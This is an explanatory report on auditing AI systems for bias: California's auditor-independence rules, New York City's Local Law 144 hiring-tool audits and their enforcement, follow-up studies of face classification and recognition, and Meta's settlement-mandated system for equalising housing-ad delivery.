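The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months can't take part. The audit report must explain the results, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any gaps in the auditor's access. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration.

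Under the Californian law's ban on auditing one's own work, an auditor may recommend a remedy, but one who designs or installs it would generally have to let someone else audit it next. This conflicts with a common picture of auditors as people who both fix problems and check the fixes. In Farley and Lansang's insurance example, the auditor finds the outdated data, introduces new controls at the company and later checks that they work.

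Companies with the most to hide can avoid a voluntary audit. Farley and Lansang argue for compulsory audits under government oversight, and Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents the voluntary approach of SB 813 as flexible. A better argument for voluntary audits is that the methods are immature. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a US digital rights group, says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest but that reliable tests remain hard to build. Requiring companies to undergo poor tests could produce false reassurance. This is more a reason to start with well-understood uses, such as hiring tools with records of thousands of applicants,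 than to leave every audit optional.

The focus on internal controls is another weakness. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text defines it as an examination of controls, much like a management certificate. Supporters can point out that verification organisations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so these organisations may well test outcomes too. But an auditor could complete a covered audit of the call-centre tool without calculating how many suitable women it turns down.

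Most of the independence rules also resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. They forbid specific conflicts of interest but let the company choose its auditor, and neither law requires anyone to repeat a sample of audits. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop an auditor from hoping to be hired again next year. The legislature also dropped a proposal to bar auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. It now bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. This may make it easier to recruit from a small pool of specialists, but it lets an auditor finish a lenient report and apply for a job with the company the next day.

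The laws offer some protections that companies' private arrangements lack. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor's employees can alert the authorities without losing their jobs. These rules would help an investigator who already suspected a false report. But rejected applicants may never see the report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the audited company. The agency can add professional standards on independence, so it could limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would probably need another law.

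## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

California left AI audits voluntary, but New York City has required them for some hiring tools since July 2023. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The evidence shows that few employers publish audits and that the published ones reveal little about how a particular employer treats its applicants.

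### What employers must do

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, proposed two versions of the detailed rules before it settled on a third. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer uses that output in one of three ways:

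- as the only factor in a decision;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose the call-centre company hires in New York. Its recruiters invite everyone who scores 60 or more, so the law applies because the score alone decides. If they gave equal weight to the score and to years of experience, the law would not cover the tool. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. It would not cover a system like Jobindex's, which recommends people for recruiters to contact, because DCWP's published answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exclude outreach and searches of CV databases.

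The law requires the employer to have an audit, not the tool's provider, which may be based outside the city's jurisdiction. A provider can commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer must still have a valid one.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group. If the tool scores applicants instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit need not cover age or disability, or compare the tool's decisions with applicants' suitability. A report on the call-centre tool would show its impact ratio of 0.63 but could omit that it rejects 45% of suitable women.

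The employer must post on its website the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, and the source of the data. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use a tool, and which characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on its website is enough.

The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but DCWP's rule does not require employers to offer one. Some accounts of the law nonetheless describe the request as a right to opt out. Other laws may require an alternative, for example for a disabled applicant, but many applicants who object to the tool can avoid it only by not applying.

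The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of such use could cost an employer about $547,500. The law's wording leaves it unclear whether the fines also multiply with the number of applicants.

The law sets no pass mark, and DCWP confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. In one worked example in DCWP's rule, an invented tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, handles those claims.

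The law therefore relies on publicity. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with poor audit results, and expected employers and providers to improve their tools to protect their reputations. This can work only if people can find the audits and learn something from them.

### Why a missing report does not prove a violation

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

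These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside a company knows whether it uses a tool that the law covers. If the students found no report, the employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. It may also have posted the report where the students didn't find it, or emailed the notice to applicants instead of putting it online. Or it may be violating the law because it doesn't know about it, started using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or prefers to keep its audit private.

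Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that researchers can confirm that an employer has complied but can't confirm that it hasn't. The 18 reports are therefore consistent with very different compliance rates. If 10% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, almost half of those employers published an audit, but if 50% used one, only 9% of them did.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The study also points out that the definition depends on how an organisation uses a tool, not only on the technology. Two employers could therefore buy the same model and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. The study has limits,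 since the researchers sent 42 invitations to get 16 interviews, and some of them had taken part in the public debate over the rules.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. They do not have to register the tools or explain to the city why they consider them exempt. Even a broad definition of covered tools would achieve little if nobody checked how employers applied it. Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because a published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and such a case could cost far more than the city's fines.

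Missing reports would be more informative if every employer that used automated screening had to file a short declaration stating whether it considered its tool covered and why. The city could check a sample of these declarations, and researchers could distinguish employers that had claimed an exemption from those that had ignored the law.

### What the published ratios show

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of the audits themselves. They searched for more than a year and found 44 reports by 31 organisations from July 2023 to early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, by an industry estimate, but much of that software may fall outside the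 law.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons by ethnicity or by ethnicity and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

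The finding that half of audits contain a warning sign may reflect much the same results as the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and they occurred independently, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio.

Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because the published ratios come from employers who were willing to publish them. Employers with poor results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't cover them.

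The metric can also hide some differences. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group score above the median, so the scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 100 applicants with the highest scores, of whom 80 are men and 20 are women. Women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's, and an audit based on the median would not show it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing groups at every possible cut-off, which would reveal the gap.

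Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. DCWP's rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were often missing.

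### Pooled, invented and missing data

An employer can rely on an audit that combines its records with those of other employers using the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine of them invite 30% of each sex, while the tenth sets a different cut-off and invites 30% of men and 15% of women. The combined rates are 30% for men and 28.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish this figure, although its own ratio is 0.5. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own records.

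Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several reports on tools made by HireVue, a provider of hiring software, contained many identical results, although different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted them. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the rules allow, but the reports did not make this clear. An applicant to one of those companies would have learned little from its report about that company's own hiring.

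Auditors may use *test data* instead of records of real applicants if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used such data, and the quality varied widely. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit did not test the hiring tool.

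The most common weakness was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for most applicants. DCWP doesn't let auditors fill these gaps with estimates. The auditor must state how many people the calculations leave out, but doesn't have to show how much including them could change the results.

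Gerchick and colleagues calculated this by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to one group, and then that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Another worked example in DCWP's rule shows how wide the range can be. It includes 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity, and the rates are 48% for men and 52% for White applicants.

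| Group | Known applicants | Selected | Reported impact ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Native American or Alaska Native, compared with White | 41 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

The result for women is fairly secure, but the one for Native American applicants is very uncertain. Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same ethnic and sex make-up as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That figure is more realistic, though the missing people may well differ from the rest.

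### The auditors the law created work for

The law created a market for bias audits before there was agreement on who was qualified to do them. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%.

An auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool and, during the audit, must not work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Clients may have kept failed audits private,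 so the published audits can't show whether the auditor was lenient.

The lack of a pass mark also limits what a conscientious auditor can achieve. *Auditing Work* identifies four roles that auditors play, and the people interviewed for it disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Many interviewees had great difficulty obtaining data from employers and providers. An auditor may want to help a client reduce discrimination, but the law requires only a report, so any further work depends on the client's willingness to pay.

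### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mainly handles issues such as misleading sales practices and workers' rights. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said that complaints had been few (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

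The number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. If an employer uses a tool without giving notice, rejected applicants have no way of knowing they have grounds to complain. Those who suspect a violation may not reach the right office. For a review covering July 2023 to June 2025, staff of New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's 311 helpline to report invented problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two real complaints in those two years.

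The Comptroller published the review in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise DCWP lacks.

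The 17 are potential violations, not 17 companies proved to have broken the law. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the comparison shows how well the city checked employers that published them, but not how many others failed to publish a required audit.

Sources disagree about how much DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller concluded proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The text of the law partly supports the Comptroller, because it lets the city go to court over violations without first receiving a complaint. But it doesn't explicitly give the city a right to inspect an employer's tools, and without that right the city would find it hard to challenge an employer who claims to be exempt.

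DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling, closer checks of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. They work for DCI, one of the main auditors under the law, which would gain business from stricter enforcement, though DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

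### What has changed in 2026

The mayor has increased DCWP's budget and staff, and the agency has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

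These changes address the weakest part of the system, but better enforcement cannot add to what the law requires. An inspector could demand a missing audit or reject one based on random numbers, but could not order an employer to stop using a tool because its impact ratio was 0.33, or require an auditor to compare groups at the cut-off the employer uses.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithms and automated hiring tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them. It doesn't amend Local Law 144, but the study could produce evidence from the city's own employment records.

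A federal decision may create a new gap in Local Law 144. The law takes the groups that an audit must compare from the categories of race, ethnicity and sex that employers are required to report to the EEOC, and in December the EEOC voted to end those reports. An employer could argue that no categories remain for an auditor to test. A court might well reject that argument, since the Council clearly meant the audits to compare people by sex and ethnicity, but the city could remove the doubt by naming the groups in its own law.

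### Whether hiring became fairer

None of these studies shows whether the law has changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits of the same tools over time, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, and others mixed old and new data. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed. Even a clear rise in the impact ratio could have come from a different mix of applicants or employers.

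A stronger study would compare applications for similar jobs inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023, and follow them to the final hiring decision. It could show whether applicants from disadvantaged groups did better where the law applied, including at employers that had dropped a biased tool and so never published an audit. Employers hold most of the necessary records, and Local Law 144 doesn't require them to give researchers access.

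## What happens after an audit finds bias

New York's law rarely made before-and-after tests possible, but researchers have run them elsewhere, on systems whose makers faced different kinds of pressure. Some companies risked only bad publicity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, answered to a US court over housing advertisements and to European equality bodies over job advertisements.

An improvement after an audit isn't necessarily due to the audit, because software often improves anyway. Suppose an audit finds that the call-centre tool rejects 45% of suitable women, and a year later the figure is 30%. If similar unaudited tools went from 45% to 35% over the same year, the audit probably accounts for only five of the 15 percentage points. Few studies have all the measurements needed for this comparison.

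### Naming companies in public

The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well Microsoft's software, IBM's software and the Chinese product Face++ could tell from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The 1,270 photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a 2021 review of algorithm audits, points out that the gaps were widest when the researchers combined the two characteristics. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

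Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in 2018 had released new versions within seven months.

| Product | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
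| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

In the re-test, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did about as badly as the other three companies had done before the publicity. This suggests that much of the other three's improvement would not have happened on its own, or not so soon. However, the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. IBM's result is also not clearly better than Kairos's, because the collection has only about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women and chance could explain a difference of 5.5 points.

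Amazon provides a second, rougher comparison because it released an updated version of its product after being named in the re-test. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several products on photographs of celebrities. The difference in error rate between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which neither earlier test had covered. Celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than those of members of parliament, so Amazon's figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable. But Clarifai's large gap on the same celebrities shows that easier photographs can't fully explain Amazon's small one.

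*Saving Face* found large gaps between groups on other tasks, even in products from the companies that had fixed gender classification. It concludes that public audits may lead companies to fix only the task on which they were tested. Similarly, a damaging report about how the call-centre tool treats women might not change how it treats older applicants. Companies would gain less from such selective fixes if auditors varied the tasks from one audit to the next and did not announce them in advance.

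### Face recognition after the publicity

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender. It did not test face recognition, so its success could not show whether recognition had become fairer. Police use recognition software to compare a photograph of a suspect with a database, and a false positive can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

In December 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, published test results for 189 face recognition algorithms. When the software had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The algorithms differed greatly, and some of the most accurate showed no detectable difference between groups when they searched a database. NIST has continued to publish results by demographic group for newer algorithms, so buyers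 can compare products. That gives developers a reason to improve, but nothing obliges a police force to buy the fairest product or replace an old one.

British police were using old facial recognition software to search the national police database. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, which measured how often a search wrongly produced a possible match. At one of the lower settings for how similar two faces must be, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

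Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to *The Guardian*. They first raised the similarity required for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The reversal gave police more possible matches but harmed people whom the software wrongly matched. Officers check possible matches before acting on them, which reduces the harm when they notice the error.

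The Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and planned to test it in early 2026. It had arranged the purchase and trial before it published the findings, so the private test results may have mattered more than the publicity. The new algorithm's result is more reassuring if the independent tests were large. Some cities have banned their police from using face recognition at all.

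### A settlement with numerical targets

Publicity had less effect on Facebook's housing advertisements. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups. Facebook promised to fix this, but journalists and researchers kept finding problems for years. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on sex, race and other protected characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements. A court approved a settlement six days later.

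Meta's civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public case record. That was a trivial sum for Meta, and the other terms mattered more. Meta had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people who resembled an existing audience, and it could not let them target people by protected characteristics. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which changes how Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement.

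Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. The system starts with the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the advertisements shown to those people. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the times Facebook has shown the housing advertisement:

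variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose women account for 50% of all advertisement views by the eligible audience but 62% of the views of an advertisement for a flat. Men's shares are then 50% and 38%, and the variance is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12%. Moving 12% of that advertisement's views from women to men would remove the variance. The calculation for ethnicity groups users as Black, Hispanic, white or other. Meta uses the sex that users report, but it estimates their ethnicity from surnames and postcodes with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, described earlier.

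If the variance is too large, the system intervenes in the automatic auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Each advertisement competes on its total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose the bid for an advertisement for a flat is 10, the estimated chance that a certain man will click on it is 5%, and its quality score is 0.2. Its total value is 10 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.7, so a rival advertisement with a value of 0.8 wins. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.4, the total rises to 0.9 and the man sees the advertisement for the flat. The part of the system that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but doesn't receive the man's sex or ethnicity.

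The settlement left the targets open, and the parties agreed on them in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* presents them as a new standard for addressing discrimination by machine learning. The targets specify the share of housing advertisements whose variance must stay within 10% and within 5%. The table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 views and the results for two four-month periods.

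| Requirement | Target | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated ethnicity, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated ethnicity, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and by a wider margin in the later period. It also met the slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 views.

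### What the reviewer could confirm

These results come from Guidehouse, a consultancy proposed and paid by Meta and accepted by the Justice Department. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each advertisement from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse had no access to individual records and ran no advertisements of its own.

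Besides repeating the calculations, Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data it had created. It found that the results depended on how certain an estimate had to be before the system assigned someone to an ethnic group. Meta used a threshold of 50%, which Guidehouse accepted as normal practice.

Meta also found a fault in its sampling while following up Guidehouse's analysis, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta estimates the make-up of each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users, and many samples were too small. Only 89.8% contained at least three quarters of the users requested, when 99.9% should have. Guidehouse calculated that the fault was too small to affect whether Meta had met its targets, and reported that the samples met the expected standard by the summer of 2024. Evidently, a reviewer that has limited access and is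 paid by the company it reviews can still prompt useful repairs, at least to the measurements.

### An independent test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. The advertisements were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

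In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Differences by sex were already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases, so the system had less to correct. Because the two advertisements in each pair were otherwise the same, the results are good evidence that the system, rather than some general change at Facebook, reduced the variance.

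The researchers could not see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the results also varied much less with the system on.

Despite this improvement, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost the advertiser 12% more. If an advertisement reaches 600 women and 400 men from an evenly divided audience, Facebook could equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer women, without showing it to any more men. Imana and colleagues found this *levelling down* in four of the six pairs for the hair product, where both groups saw less of the advertisement than before.

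The researchers also tested a simple alternative, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group than a single campaign with Meta's system. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not a necessary consequence of equal treatment.

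The targets have two gaps. They count views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex. They also give every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues looked at 32,867 political advertisements, which they assumed to be similar in size to housing advertisements, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Meta could in theory have met the 81% target for ethnicity without correcting the largest advertisements, leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers don't show that it did, but the reviewer could have checked by reporting results separately for large and small advertisements.

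Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement again with job and credit labels. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of views without the system, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with the job and credit labels, which was much closer to the result without the system. This part of the study used only one advertisement, repeated with three audiences, so its results may not apply to job and credit advertisements in general. But they suggest that Meta applied the correction more strictly where a court could enforce a target.

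The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's record of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering the period to August 2024. It doesn't show whether Meta met the targets over the last 22 months of the agreement, or whether the system still runs at the same strength. Unless the agreement was extended, it no longer obliges Meta to keep variance within the limits. A longer agreement, or a duty to keep publishing the figures after oversight ended, would have made it easier to spot if Meta quietly relaxed the system.

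### Facebook's job advertisements in Europe

In Europe, equality bodies acted on tests run by outsiders. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs in 2022 and 2023. It tested six countries, including the Netherlands, India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by the American broadcaster KVIA. Men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of those who saw ones for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

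Only Meta could examine the cause of the disparity. But on 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that, under Dutch equality law, the tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex, which Meta then had to disprove. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm, but did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' law firm, adds that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it did so.

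Shifting the burden of proof to the company gives an outside audit much more force. In New York, researchers cannot establish a violation if an employer publishes nothing, whereas under the Dutch approach a company that stays silent about its own system loses the case. This can force companies to defend themselves against a poorly designed test, but they are best placed to expose its flaws because they hold the full data.

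The French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta replied in November that it disagreed and was "assessing our options". The US court could enforce the housing settlement, but neither of these bodies can force Meta to change the algorithm, because the Dutch institute's rulings aren't legally binding and the French watchdog only made a recommendation. The complainants could take the findings to court, where they would be useful evidence.

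Meta has pointed out that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. That rule can prevent an employer from excluding women, but it left in place the main source of the disparity in Global Witness's tests, which was Facebook's own choice of audience.

A correction would also be technically feasible. Meta's American system measures such differences and reduces them while an advertisement is running. For sex, it uses what users report rather than guesses based on surnames or postcodes. Meta could object that showing women more advertisements for mechanic jobs would waste employers' money. Costs did rise in the American tests, but the tests also identified a cheaper method.

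The two rulings establish that outside tests can support a legal finding against a large company, but they don't establish that Facebook now shows job advertisements more equally. Researchers could check by repeating the original tests in all six countries with the same advertisements and budgets. If the gap between men and women had narrowed in France and the Netherlands but not in India or South Africa, the rulings would be a likely cause. If it had narrowed everywhere, Meta might have changed the algorithm worldwide, either in response to the rulings or for its own reasons, and researchers would need its internal records to find out which.

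## Direct control by forbidding data or uses

The housing settlement gave Meta numerical targets and let the company choose how to meet them. A legislature can also intervene earlier, by forbidding certain data, such as an applicant's sex, or by banning a use of AI. Such rules seem easier to enforce than a bias test, because an inspector can check whether a credit model uses sex as an input without choosing a fairness measure. But studies of lending and hiring show that forbidding data can increase the inequality it is meant to reduce.

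### When a regulator should prescribe the method

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by whether they prescribe a firm's methods, its results or its planning. The table applies their scheme to the call-centre tool.

| What the rule prescribes | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The model may not use commuting distance | Firms work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly |
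| Results | The tool must invite suitable men and suitable women at rates no more than five points apart | The regulator can measure results accurately at low cost |
| Planning | The provider must have a procedure for finding and correcting bias | Neither condition holds |

The third kind works only if the regulator can make firms plan seriously and then act on their plans. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but not to carry them out.

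The scheme assumes that the goal is settled and that the government wants to reach it at the lowest cost. It also assumes that firms usually know better than the government how to do so but have too little reason to try. On these assumptions, prescribing methods is a poor way to regulate AI. Providers build their tools in different ways and change them often, so a single rule will demand too much of some and too little of others. Such a rule also gives providers no reason to look for a better method.

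Results would be a better target, but the regulator can only partly measure them. Selection rates are easy to collect, but an employer rarely learns how many suitable people it rejected. That may be one reason the first harmonised standard for the AI Act requires planning.

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess focus on what the regulator can observe. In their mathematical model, a lender builds a credit model too complex for the regulator to understand fully. The regulator can either require a simple model with a few variables, which it can inspect completely, or allow the complex model and audit a simplified description of it. In the second case, the regulator controls how the scores depend on a few chosen variables, and the lender decides the rest.

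The two sides want different scores, because the lender cares only about accurate predictions and the regulator also cares about equality. The audit serves the regulator better when:

error in describing the disagreement < error of a simple model in matching the regulator's ideal scores

Under the model's assumptions, the best variables to audit are those that best predict which group a person belongs to. Suppose a hiring algorithm uses degrees and career gaps, and women have more career gaps than men. Even if degrees explain more of the scores, an auditor who looks only at degrees will miss the source of the inequality.

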